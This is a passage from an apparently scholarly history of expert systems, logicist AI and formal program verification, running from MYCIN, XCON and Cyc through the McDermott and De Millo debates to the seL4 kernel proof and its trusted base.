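The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN beat the best of them by two ratings out of 80, too few to show that it was better, but the test is good evidence that it was about as good. It also recommended drugs sparingly. Like MYCIN, the hospital's doctors had missed no treatable infection, but partly by prescribing several broad-spectrum drugs at once.

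The winning score was only 65% because the judges disagreed with one another. For one patient with meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin. Four judges had chosen the same drug, but the other four wanted to add a second antibiotic until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they marked MYCIN's choice as unacceptable. Anyone writing a formal specification of "appropriate treatment" would have had to decide which four judges were right.

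Every patient in the study had infectious meningitis, and a person had already condensed each patient's history into a summary. The test therefore measured MYCIN's competence inside its domain and could not have revealed brittleness. Yu and colleagues called for further study in a clinical setting.

### The cholera patient

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, John McCarthy (1984), who had proposed the advice taker a quarter of a century earlier, agreed that MYCIN matched the experts when people used it as intended. He then described a case outside its domain. When someone told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before the two weeks were up.

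McCarthy traced this to the program's ontology, the set of things its variables can stand for. MYCIN had variables for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but none for illness, death or patients. Without a variable for patients, the program could not compare one patient with another, which would have made it hard to extend MYCIN to learn from experience. The advice about cholera contains no mistake within this vocabulary, since the drug does act on the bacterium, but the vocabulary cannot express that diarrhoea is killing the patient.

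He thought this advice would do no harm if a doctor was using the program, because any doctor knows that the diarrhoea of cholera needs treatment and would look elsewhere for how to treat it. He believed the program did reasonably well without common sense as long as its user had some and understood the program's limits.

MYCIN never went into routine use. McCarthy asked experts whether someone should sell it to doctors for their microcomputers, and they disagreed. Some would have accepted selling it if someone kept the rules up to date. Legionnaires' disease, for example, was understood only after the program was finished, and MYCIN would respond to the name of a new bacterium with "unrecognized response". Others thought it was fit only for experiments because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limits.

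### XCON and the upkeep of rules

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose the components of their computers from a long catalogue, which changed faster than medicine does. Some orders combined incompatible parts, and others left out essential ones. Technical editors corrected the orders by hand, which delayed production, and several attempts to automate their work had failed.

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not the Drew McDermott of the Yale shooting problem) wrote a rule-based program for the job, which he called R1 and DEC renamed XCON. It takes an order, adds whatever is missing and draws diagrams of how the parts go together. McDermott (1980) writes in *R1* that the program has enough knowledge of the components and their constraints that at each step "it simply recognizes what to do".

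Few domains could suit an expert system better than XCON's. DEC had designed every component, and anyone who tried to assemble the cabinet would soon find out whether a configuration was right. But the number of rules kept growing. Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, a talk that a DEC engineer gave in 1983, puts the program at about 750 rules on delivery in 1980, about 1,000 a year later and 2,500 by the time of the talk. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that it had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year, which is some 3,100 rules a year, or 60 a week. Wright (1993) cites a similar estimate from DEC, that 40 to 50 per cent of the program's product knowledge changed annually.

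Polit says that DEC kept modifying the program to accommodate new options, so these changes do not mean that the rules were wrong when written. A correct rule about last year's cabinet may not apply to this year's. DEC had expected to take over a finished program and run it, but it had to form a group to maintain it. Most of the group's members were not AI experts, and none had used the program's language. They needed about a year and a great deal of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could manage alone. DEC later gave its trainees a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

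The program's structure made the work harder. Several rules could match the same situation, and a built-in strategy chose among them, so adding a rule could affect when the old ones applied. Soloway and colleagues found the program's performance satisfactory but wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to change. DEC responded by designing a new rule language, RIME, and rewriting the system in it.

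DEC evidently thought XCON was worth the trouble. The usual estimate is that it saved the company $25 million a year, though this figure is secondhand. It comes here from a Middlesex University teaching page, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, which also says the program had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy.

Richards (2009) argues in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* that troubles like DEC's arose because early builders wrongly expected a thorough analysis at the start to produce a complete model, and so gave little thought to maintenance. With ripple-down rules, the initial model isn't expected to be complete. When an expert catches a wrong answer, they add an exception to the rule that produced it, so the correction applies only where the old rule went wrong.

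### Cyc

Douglas Lenat concluded that narrow programs would stay brittle until somebody wrote down the general knowledge that specialists take for granted. In his examples, a car-loan program might approve a teenager who claims to have held the same job for twenty years, and a skin-disease program might diagnose a rusty car with measles. In 1984 he started Cyc at MCC, a research consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas. His team set out to encode what encyclopedia writers assume their readers already know, such as that people are younger than their parents and that a dead person stays dead.

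In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. He expected that by the mid-1990s the system would have enough knowledge to learn most of the rest by reading, with people tutoring it more than entering knowledge by hand.

The team soon found that it could not keep so much knowledge consistent. For example, vampires don't exist, but Dracula is a vampire. A table is solid to someone laying it and mostly empty space to a physicist. Cyc therefore divides its assertions into microtheories, which are groups of statements that share some assumptions, such as those of a novel, a profession or a period of history. Statements within a microtheory have to agree with one another, but two microtheories may contradict each other. In effect, an assertion in Cyc means that a sentence p is true in context c, and additional rules determine when p can be carried over into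 another context. This solved the consistency problem, but an answer could be correct in its own microtheory and still wrong for the question at hand if someone, or the program, had picked the wrong microtheory.

In 1995 Lenat reported that a person-century of work had gone into Cyc, which by then had about a million hand-written axioms on some 100,000 concepts. In a long critical history of the project written in 2025, Yuxi Liu put the eventual totals at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The labour was more than five times what Lenat had estimated in 1986, and Cyc had still not reached the point where it would learn mainly by reading.

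Cyc did find users. Lenat's company, Cycorp, which took over the project in the mid-1990s, worked with the Cleveland Clinic on a tool that turned medical researchers' questions into searches of patient records. Cycorp also built a knowledge base on terrorism for American analysts and a program that taught arithmetic by having children correct a simulated pupil. Most of these applications were specialised, and each needed further knowledge about its field.

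People have judged Cyc very differently, partly because they have had little evidence. It never had a test like MYCIN's, and Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who were sympathetic to its aims, noted in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of its contents and abilities. Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher, called it a catastrophic failure. In 2023, shortly before Lenat died, he and Marcus argued that language models are fluent but untrustworthy and that a system like Cyc could check their answers by reasoning in explicit steps. Liu's history concludes instead that forty years of hand-written knowledge brought general intelligence no closer.

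The critics have the better case on Cyc's original goal. Language models now draw everyday inferences of the kind Lenat wanted, and they learned to do so from text. But Lenat's last proposal was to use logic to check answers. A reasoner that checks an answer needs only the facts relevant to it, whereas Cyc had to be ready for any question.

### Three failures called brittleness

In this history, the word "brittle" covers at least three problems: the labour of writing and updating rules, gaps in the rules at the edge of the domain, and the lack of any warning when a case falls outside it. McCarthy's definition combines two complaints, that the programs were hard to extend and that they usually could not detect their own limits. Each problem differently affects a formal model that people use only to check another system.

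The amount of work depends on how much the specification covers. MYCIN had to recommend treatments, so it needed rules about every bacterium that might be causing an infection. If a hospital only wants to prove that an automated prescriber never gives penicillin to a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy, the model needs the allergy records and a table of which drugs are penicillins, but no facts about meningitis. One person could write the table in an afternoon. If the hospital wants to prove that the prescriber never harms anyone, the model has to describe everything about a drug and a patient that could lead to harm, and the task begins to resemble Cyc.

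Even the small table has to be kept up to date. When a company markets a new penicillin under an unfamiliar name, a table of forbidden drugs will not include it, and an allergic patient could be given it. The hospital can instead list the drugs known not to be penicillins and allow the prescriber to give allergic patients only those. An outdated table then leads to refusals of safe drugs rather than allergic reactions. XCON's history suggests there could be many such refusals in a field that changes quickly. Language models can now draft such tables and rules in minutes, but somebody still has to check the drafts against the drugs in stock.

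Gaps in the knowledge can be more or less dangerous in a checker than they were in MYCIN, depending on whether the specification names the harm. In the cholera case, suppose the specification requires that no bacteria remain after two weeks. A proof that tetracycline achieves this could be correct, and the patient would still die. If the specification instead requires the patient to be alive after two weeks, the model has to state when patients die. A cautious modeller would over-approximate by assuming that a patient could die at any time unless the model rules it out. Nobody could then prove that tetracycline alone meets the specification, and the failed attempt would draw attention to the missing treatment.

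MYCIN could not withhold its approval like this, because it gave advice from the rules it had. In medicine, though, refusing can also do harm. A slow robot can stop if it cannot prove its next move safe, but a patient with meningitis may die if the prescriber waits. To approve any treatment at all, the modeller has to add conditions under which patients survive, and each condition raises the qualification problem again.

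Like MYCIN, a proof assistant does not check whether its premises are true of a particular patient, so it gives no warning when they are false. MYCIN did crudely guard the edge of its domain by rejecting any word not on its lists. This kept out a newly discovered bacterium but not cholera, because MYCIN accepted the organism's name and had no rule excluding the disease.

One advantage of a proof here is that its premises are written down, so engineers can attach a sensor to each one that they can measure. Some early programs compared their expectations with the facts in a similar way. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, describe Sophie, which reasoned from the principles of how devices work. It predicted a device's output, and when the actual output differed, it used the same principles to suggest which part had broken. Such a mismatch can equally mean that the model does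 not fit the system.

Such a monitor can only compare quantities that the model contains. MYCIN had no variable for whether the patient was dying, so no one could have set an alarm on it. Even an alarm might have come too late, because untreated cholera can kill within hours. In McCarthy's account, the safeguard was the doctor, who knew what cholera does and read the advice before anyone acted on it. A system that acts without a doctor needs another way to catch cases that nobody wrote down.

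## Drew McDermott's 1987 break with logicist AI

Expert systems such as MYCIN failed on cases that nobody had written down. One remedy was to write down much more, and Patrick Hayes, who had set out the situation calculus with McCarthy in 1969, had already proposed this for everyday physics. His 1978 "Naive Physics Manifesto", quoted in *Naive Physics. Gestures of Intuition*, called for a formalisation of "a large part of ordinary everyday knowledge of the physical world". Drew McDermott joined the effort but publicly gave it up in 1987 because he thought deduction was a weak account of thinking. Other critics blamed the difficulty of describing the world formally, the lack of probabilities or the amount of computation that inference requires. These explanations have very different consequences for verification.

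### The Naive Physics Manifesto

Hayes thought AI had spent too long on toy worlds, such as a table of blocks, where a researcher could tailor the axioms to one program. He wanted researchers to write a single large theory of what people know about containers, supports, liquids and so on, before anyone decided how programs would use it.

Hayes started with liquids, which are awkward because they have no shape of their own and can merge and divide. While someone pours coffee, some of it is in the pot, some in the air and some in the cup. He described this with "histories", which are bounded pieces of space and time, such as the inside of a cup between noon and one o'clock. Things interact only where their histories meet, so an axiom about pouring coffee does not have to include the fact that a distant lake stays full. This made the frame problem easier, but someone still had to work out which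 histories meet.

McCarthy shared the goal but thought histories were a burden in most everyday reasoning. In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), he listed what makes such reasoning hard: people have no clear boundary between what they are thinking about and the rest of the world, they lack measurements and an exact theory, and they could not do the calculations even if they had both. Physics helps with only some of this reasoning. Someone who drops a barometer off a roof and times its fall can calculate the building's height from s = ½gt², but they need common sense to choose that formula and to know when to start the watch.

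An engineer who wants to prove something about a pump has an easier job, because she can measure the pump, look up the physics and run computations overnight. It is harder for her to isolate the pump from its surroundings, since even in a sealed room it may share a power line with other machines.

### McDermott's argument

Reichgelt (1987) listed the people who had held the logicist position, among them Hayes, McCarthy and "indeed Drew McDermott himself". In "A Critique of Pure Reason", which the journal *Computational Intelligence* published with a set of replies, McDermott first reconstructed the position he was leaving:

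1. An intelligent program needs a great deal of knowledge.
2. The program must represent this knowledge somehow.
3. People can and should write the knowledge down before they write the program.
4. The notation needs a semantics, a theory of what its sentences mean, and the only candidate is the one that the logician Alfred Tarski devised.

Tarski's semantics specifies the states of affairs in which a sentence is true. This determines which conclusions follow deductively from a set of axioms, but not which conclusions a thinker should draw. So until a program exists, the only way to test the axioms is to see what one can deduce from them. If most thinking is deduction, this is a good test, and axioms that pass it should work for almost any program. Otherwise, axioms can pass it and still be useless for the thinking programs have to do.

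McDermott concluded that "very few interesting inferences are deductions". The unsigned draft *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986) quotes this line to answer it. One of his examples was the inference from an empty soda cup to its cause. If our axiom is that the cup is empty after someone drinks the soda, we can deduce that the cup is empty from the fact that someone drank the soda, but not the reverse, because the cup may have leaked. We could make the inference a deduction by adding an axiom that lists everything that can empty a cup and then ruling out the other causes one by one, but this needs the same completeness assumption as Reiter's axioms for the gun.

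Another of his examples was whether a paper clip could serve as a key chain. The answer depends on topology, geometry and the properties of wire. If all these facts are in one logical language, a program can combine them, but the logic does not specify which ones to combine. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, agreed with McDermott but thought he had not gone far enough. In their view, logic can show that a line of reasoning is sound but is no basis for finding one. They wanted to return logic to its original purpose of letting people inspect the output of a reasoning process and see its assumptions and steps.

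Proof checkers serve this purpose, whatever kind of thinking produced the design. So if McDermott was right about why logicist AI failed, we can infer little about verification from that failure. He never rejected deduction itself. "Deduction is wonderful", he wrote to Parsia on a mailing list in 2003, but he doubted that it covered even a plurality of reasoning tasks.

### The defences and the replies

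McDermott considered and rejected several defences of the logicist programme. One was that deduction idealises thought, just as physicists idealise motion by ignoring friction. He objected that an idealisation has to preserve the main part of what it describes. Another defence appealed to a metatheory, a second set of axioms about how to use the original axioms. He thought it would need so much detail about each case that "we might as well admit that we are programming after all".

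Logicists could also cite the success of Prolog, a programming language based on logic, but McDermott counted this as a success for a programming technique, not for a theory of thinking. Another defence was that nonmonotonic logic would capture the missing inferences. McDermott cited the Yale shooting problem against it and complained that such logics are uncomputable. McCarthy answered that his own group had already produced two formalisms that gave the right result for the shooting problem. He admitted in another set of notes, *Logic in AI* (1986), that he would have persisted even if things were as gloomy as McDermott said, "largely because that's what I know how to do".

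McCarthy also defended the use of everyday words in narrow technical senses within a formal theory, provided that nobody tries to "sneak the extra connotations back in" without changing the axioms. Specifications carry the same danger. If engineers define "safe" to mean that the pressure stays below a limit, they can prove the plant safe in that sense while a pipe leaks poison.

The reply that matters most for verification was to McDermott's denial that people prove their plans will work. McCarthy, a leading logicist, answered in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* that people do something very like this within a model of the situation. But he conceded that matching the model to the world, and convincing oneself that the match is good enough, takes other kinds of reasoning as well as deduction. This is the problem of model adequacy.

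*Difficulties with logic approach to AI* argues that what counts as a deduction changes over time. Someone who has never studied geometry can see that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles, but this could be proved only once deductive geometry had been developed. Similarly, nobody could deduce that a program in the language ALGOL tests for prime numbers until researchers had given ALGOL a formal semantics. The draft says that each such advance took years of slow work, and it expects formalizing everyday physics to take at least as long. This is a good answer to the claim that a subject without a formal theory today can never have one, but it gives no reason to expect a theory of any particular subject soon.

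Other replies disagreed about whether to write the description before the program. Bobrow and Stefik compared the logicist plan to a style of programming in which "one must first get the specifications right". They had found that missing knowledge comes to light only when an expert works with a program and sees where it goes wrong. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, accepted most of McDermott's critique but called specification before implementation "the enduring attraction of the logicist method". He wanted to extend it from facts to preferences and plans, because the conclusions worth drawing depend on what a thinker wants as well as what it believes.

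Verification can accommodate both views up to a point. Engineers need a fixed specification for the final proof, but they can revise it beforehand whenever a test or a failed proof exposes a mistake. Bobrow and Stefik's method works less well where only real use would expose the mistake and the first accident would be a catastrophe.

### Models that contradict each other

McDermott's critique was about what deduction leaves out, but Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, thought the deeper problem was contradiction. He used "microtheory", a word that Cyc also adopted, for a small, consistent mathematical model, such as a spreadsheet of projected sales. Many microtheories bear on the safety of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. We can deduce in one that the plant is safe on 1 July 1987, and in another that it is not. Both deductions can be valid,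 and we cannot use logic to decide which microtheory to believe.

Hewitt also explained why a proof cannot settle this. A proof's text contains everything needed to check it, so different people can check it at different times and places, and checking it "cannot require making any observations". He proposed that organisations resolve conflicts between microtheories through "due process", in which people gather evidence, debate, negotiate and record how they decided.

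When two models of a plant disagree, engineers can also build an over-approximation that allows everything either model allows, and try to prove the plant safe in that. If they succeed, the plant is safe as long as one of the models is right. But an over-approximation doesn't help when people disagree about what they want. Hewitt's example is a company that wants both more profit per sale and a larger market share. One microtheory implies that it should raise its price, and another that it should not. Somebody has to decide between such aims before engineers have a specification to verify the system against.

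Contradictions within a single set of axioms are more dangerous. Birnbaum (1991), in *Rigor mortis*, pointed out that a machine with inconsistent beliefs can deduce anything. Suppose the axioms about a plant imply both "valve A is open" and "valve A is not open". The first implies "valve A is open or the plant is safe", which together with the second implies "the plant is safe". A proof assistant would accept this proof, and also a proof that the plant is unsafe.

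Birnbaum was attacking logic as an account of minds, whose beliefs come from perception and learning and are bound to conflict somewhere. A safety proof has fewer axioms, and if people can describe one complete state of affairs in which they are all true, the axioms are consistent.

Proved conclusions can still be false. Nils Nilsson, the logicist whom Birnbaum was answering, wrote that a designer chooses sentences so that, "whatever the world actually is, he guesses it is a member of the set". The set consists of the sentences' models, which in logic are the interpretations that make them all true. A conclusion proved from the sentences is true in every model, so it is true in the real world if the guess is right. Each added axiom makes more conclusions provable but also shrinks the set, and may exclude the real world from it.

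### Rival explanations

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, gave a more sweeping explanation than McDermott's. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a later edition of his 1972 book, Dreyfus (1992) argued that skill is not a matter of following rules. A learner may drive by rules about when to change gear, but an experienced driver responds to the road and the sound of the engine without consulting rules. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, complained in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus treated his own failure to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none existed. Neural networks have since supported part of each man's argument, because they acquire skills without anyone writing the rules but still run on computers.

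We can require that a car stay in its lane without knowing the rules behind a driver's skill, so this part of Dreyfus's case hardly affects verification. But he also argued that skill depends on a background of bodily and social understanding that nobody can list as facts. A driver with that background will cross the line to avoid a child. If Dreyfus was right about this, people can formally specify that a car stays in its lane, but not that it drives considerately.

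In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that robots should do without a central description of the world. His robots had layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, each linking sensors to motors. One robot collected soda cans from people's offices. Such a robot senses the world again instead of consulting a model of it. But proving that it never falls down the stairs still requires a description of the robot and the stairs.

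Frequent sensing can make that description simpler, as with the robot that watches the swing door. Brooks also complained that AI researchers, by giving their programs tidy descriptions, did the hard part themselves, which was deciding what to leave out. People who write a world model for a proof also have to decide what to leave out.

Judea Pearl thought logic had no good way to handle uncertainty. McCarthy and Hayes had rejected probabilities in 1969 because people lack the information to assign the numbers. A complete probability table for 30 yes-or-no facts needs over a billion numbers, one for each of the 2³⁰ combinations. A Bayesian network links each fact only to those that directly influence it. If no fact has more than three direct influences, each fact needs at most 2³ = 8 numbers, and the whole network needs at most 240.

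Pearl's explanation is a reason to seek a different kind of guarantee, a bound on the probability of harm. That bound still depends on an adequate model, because the network needs fewer probabilities only by assuming that most facts do not influence each other directly. Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, and each fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million times. If one failure in ten is due to a flood that stops both, they fail together at least once in 10,000 times. Omitting the flood makes a double failure look about 100 times less likely than it is, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake.

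Inference was also slow. Fifty yes-or-no facts have about 10¹⁵ combinations, and nobody knows a method for deciding what follows from such facts that avoids exponential work in the worst case. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of the logic that Hayes used, whether it follows from given axioms. These limits are a serious obstacle for a machine that has to deduce its next action in seconds, but much less so for verification, where the search can take weeks. If nobody finds a proof, the system does not get approval, and people lose a useful system that may well have been safe.

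Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offered an explanation in "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) that has become popular since neural networks became dominant. He argued that search and learning, which make use of growing computing power, eventually outperform methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. Two of his main examples are chess and Go. The rules of both games are short, exact and complete, so a perfect world model was available from the start. Hand-written knowledge of strategy still lost to search and learning, and the difficulty of describing the world formally cannot be the reason.

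Sutton added that space, objects and other agents are part of an endlessly complex outside world, and concluded that people should not build them into AI systems. This claim is more relevant to verification, but its relevance depends on how much of that world a specification covers.

### How much the decline can prove

The argument from decline holds only if logicist AI failed because nobody could describe the open world adequately in logic. Dreyfus's claim about background understanding and Hewitt's claim that models of real situations contradict one another both support this explanation. McDermott's explanation does not, and neither does the amount of computation that inference requires.

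It is hard to tell from the history which of these explanations is right, because the programme had all of these troubles at once. Suppose we start by thinking it equally likely that the world resists formal description and that it does not. If it does, logicist AI was certain to fail. If it does not, the programme might still have failed for other reasons, such as slow inference. If the chance of that was 10%, learning that the programme failed raises the probability that the world resists formal description from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. If the chance was 80%, the probability rises only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 56%.

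The second figure is closer to the truth. The problem McDermott raised would probably have been enough to stop a machine meant to think by deduction, even if logic described the world well. The failure of logicist AI is therefore weak evidence that nobody can formally describe a given part of the world. Better evidence comes from trying to describe that part, such as a computer's memory or an aircraft in flight, and comparing the description with the real thing.

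## Proving programs correct: the early dispute and the seL4 kernel

A computer program is easier to describe in logic than a patient or a pot of coffee, because it already consists of symbols that follow fixed rules. Formal verification still had its own crisis while logicist AI was declining. Critics argued in 1979 that nobody would have good reason to believe a proof about a program, and in 1988 that such proofs were impossible in principle. Researchers have since proved an operating-system kernel and a compiler correct, and others have tried hard to break them, so we can compare the critics' predictions with the results.

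### Proof as a social process

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, began with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. They described a proof as a message that a mathematician explains at a blackboard, referees read, and others restate in their own terms and use in further proofs. This process exposes errors, though sometimes slowly. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before someone found the flaw.

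They thought a proof about a program would never go through this process, because it would be too long and dull for anyone to read. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". He would have to take it on faith. They added that he would never actually see that message, because any program of useful size contains mistakes.

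Some of their objections apply even if people do read the proofs. Someone has to turn informal requirements into a formal specification, and no proof can cover that step. Real specifications are also long and peculiar. The French national railway's payroll involved more than 3,000 pay rates, including separate rates for going uphill and downhill. Specifications change daily, and De Millo and colleagues saw no reason why a proof about one version of a program should help with the next. They also feared overconfidence. They were reminded of the *Titanic* by Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, whose designers made no special provision for handling errors in running programs because they expected every Euclid program to be verified.

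Many readers wrote to the journal in praise of the paper, including Pomerantz and Glazer (1979) in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Pomerantz, a business manager, was glad to learn why he should not look for proofs of his company's programs. In the same set of letters, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport compared programmers who only test their work to pre-Euclidean geometers, who could check a theorem only by drawing some diagrams. W. D. Maurer, who also defended verification, accepted the point about the informal step. He said we can prove that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is what the users wanted. A verified program might still send out a cheque for $0.00 because its specification did not rule this out. Maurer offered to prove a two-page cheque-writing program correct for about $10,000, and admitted that this was not worth the money.

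The three critics replied that if a proof was meant to raise confidence in a program without guaranteeing it was perfect, someone had to show that it actually raised confidence. They knew of no objective evidence that proofs worked better than ordinary testing. The demand was fair, and strong evidence of that kind did not appear for about thirty years.

### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning radar station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. The officers who assessed the threat doubted the report, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. When people recognised the cause, they could not override the alarm because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

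Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, thought that proving the warning program correct would not have prevented the false alarm. Designers begin with a model of the part of the world that concerns them, which leaves out nearly everything else, and write both the specification and the program in terms of that model. A proof can show that the program meets the specification, but not that the model fits the world. If the designers never thought of the moon, it appears in neither the specification nor the program, and the proof can still succeed. Smith therefore wanted to replace "correctness" with "relative consistency", since a proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree.

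He illustrated how easily they can agree on the wrong thing. Suppose a program must factor a number C, and the specification requires numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Someone proves that the program meets this specification, runs it on 14 and gets 1 and 14. The specification should have excluded 1, so they add that neither A nor B may equal 1. The program could then return −1 and −14, which still meets the amended specification.

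Testing might catch this mistake, because the person who runs the program knows which factors they wanted. Smith argued that a simulation could not have caught the moonrise, since programmers build simulations from the same models. Only real-world use tests the model itself. He therefore worried about "Star Wars", the missile-defence system the Reagan administration was planning. It would need an estimated ten million lines of code, and nobody could test it in a real attack.

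Smith was right about what a proof covers, but that doesn't make every model equally doubtful, since an omission matters only if it affects the property being proved. He considered some subjects, such as the flight paths of aircraft approaching an airport, much easier to model than a negotiation. Over-approximation might also have helped, as in the cholera case, because an engineer who allowed for radar echoes from unknown objects could not have proved that every alarm meant an attack.

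### Can anyone prove what a machine will do?

In *Program Verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer made the more sweeping claim that verification could not completely guarantee a program's performance, even in theory. He was replying to C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of the field, who had written in 1969 that people could in principle work out all the consequences of running a program from its text by pure deduction. Fetzer argued that this confuses algorithms with running programs. He held that we can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is an abstract structure, but that a program running on a computer is a physical process, and we know what physical processes will do only from experience.

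If "running a program" means running it on a physical machine, Fetzer was right, because a proof about the program's text cannot rule out a power cut. The mathematician Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, accepted this but did not think it was unique to programs. Astronomers prove theorems about a mathematical model of the solar system, and the theorems are useful because the model fits the real one. Barwise thought models of computers were better than most, because people build computers and know how they work. Fetzer later insisted that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics. Much of the dispute had been about how much certainty the word "proof" implied.

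Barwise thought a computer's surroundings and users were far harder to model. McCarthy (1989) made a similar distinction in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, an unfinished reply to the critics, using the example of a program that tells aircraft when to land. One specification might require that the program never clear an aircraft to land until the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets it is a purely mathematical question, provided that "left the runway" refers to what the program's sensors report. Another specification might require that the aircraft land safely. Proving this also requires assuming that the sensors work, the pilots obey, and no aircraft is flying outside the system. McCarthy wanted engineers to write both specifications and to prove, within a theory of pilots and aircraft, that meeting the first ensures the second.

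Comparisons with physics tend to hide how sensitive programs are to small errors. In many physical models, small errors in the assumptions lead to small errors in the conclusions, but De Millo and colleagues had pointed out that changing a single bit can ruin a program. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Testing would probably miss such a fault, which is a good reason to prove things about programs. The same sensitivity is also a reason to worry about a model of a computer that is only nearly right.

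Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 plan for guaranteed safe AI, has blamed the 1979 paper for setting computer science back by decades. Lamport supports a milder version of this charge. In a note on his *Letter to the Editor*, he complained that the paper had offered readers a choice between sensible engineering without any verification and an unrealistic form of verification that only naive enthusiasts wanted, although he admitted that there were quite a few of them. But funding for verification continued. Smith wrote in 1985 that the American Defense Department had spent many millions of dollars on it over the previous ten years, and Barwise reported in 1989 that people were still spending millions on it annually. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives a simpler explanation, that industry avoided verification because, for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent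 them.

### From specification to binary

The best-known example of that cost is seL4. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine and keeps other programs apart, so one mistake in it can expose everything else. Gerwin Klein and his colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research institute, finished proving seL4 correct in 2009 with the proof assistant Isabelle. It consisted of 8,700 lines of code in the language C. According to Kleppmann, the proof took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years, which is 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for every line of C. (Language models have since made such proofs much cheaper.)

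The proof connects increasingly detailed descriptions of the same kernel:

- The abstract specification states what each operation does. For example, when the kernel chooses which program to run next, the specification allows any program that is ready.
- The executable specification, which the team derived from a prototype, states how the kernel makes the choice, using queues and priorities.
- The C code does the same thing with arrays and pointers.
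- The binary is the list of machine instructions that a compiler produces from the C code.

One description refines another if everything it can do is something the other allows. If B(x) stands for the set of possible behaviours of x, the chain is:

B(binary) ⊆ B(C code) ⊆ B(executable specification) ⊆ B(abstract specification)

If the C code didn't remove a waiting program from the queue, the kernel could run a program that isn't ready. The abstract specification forbids this, so the proof would fail. The 2009 proof went only as far as the C code. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein extended it to the binary for an ARM processor.

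The abstract specification is therefore an over-approximation of the binary, meaning that it allows everything the binary can do. Engineers who over-approximate a door have to judge whether their model allows everything the door can do. The seL4 team could prove that their specification did so for the binary, because a binary is also a text, and its behaviour can be derived from a description of what each machine instruction does. A proof that no behaviour in the abstract specification lets one program overwrite another's memory without permission therefore also holds for the binary.

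However, refinement does not preserve every property. Suppose a specification allows a program to output either 0 or 1, and the program outputs one bit of somebody's password. Either output is allowed, but the program leaks part of the password. The team had to remove such choices from the abstract specification before they could prove that the kernel keeps programs' data secret.

Testing had found 16 defects in the C code before the team verified it, and the proof work found another 144. The message "VERIFIED" did eventually appear, for a program almost 30 times as long as the one De Millo and colleagues had imagined. De Millo and colleagues were right that few people would read such a proof, but a proof assistant checks every line, so people can concentrate on the much shorter specification. They were also partly right about the difficulty of updating a proof when the program changes. Klein's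 team could repair the proof with little work after changing one function, but a small feature that affected many data structures could require a great deal of new work.

### The trusted base of one guarantee

Suppose a phone uses seL4 to run a game and a banking app, and we want to be sure the game cannot read the bank password. The trusted base is everything the proof does not check but that must be right for the proof to guarantee this. McCarthy's draft listed problems that a proof about a program does not rule out: the machine may fail, its manual may describe it wrongly, the compiler or the proof checker may contain errors, and the specification may not express what the customer wanted. The table applies his list to the phone and adds some assumptions that the seL4 team stated.

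| Part | How it could expose the password | What the seL4 team did about it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | A fault flips a bit in the table of memory permissions | Assumed that the processor works |
| Description of the processor | An instruction does something that the description omits | Used a description that researchers at Cambridge had tested against real ARM boards |
| Compiler | It turns correct C into wrong instructions | Trusted it in 2009 and checked its output from 2013 |
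| Boot code | It gives the game access to the bank's memory before the verified code takes over | Trusted about 1,200 lines |
| Hand-written machine code | It leaves the bank's data in a register when the game starts to run | Trusted about 600 lines |
| Timing | The game infers the password from how long its own operations take | Left time out of the model |
| Proof checker | It accepts an invalid proof | Relied on Isabelle's small core |
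| Specification | It allows the game a kind of access that nobody intended | Proved further theorems about it and tested the kernel |

The phone's configuration matters too. If the phone's maker gives the game permission to read all memory, the kernel will correctly allow it.

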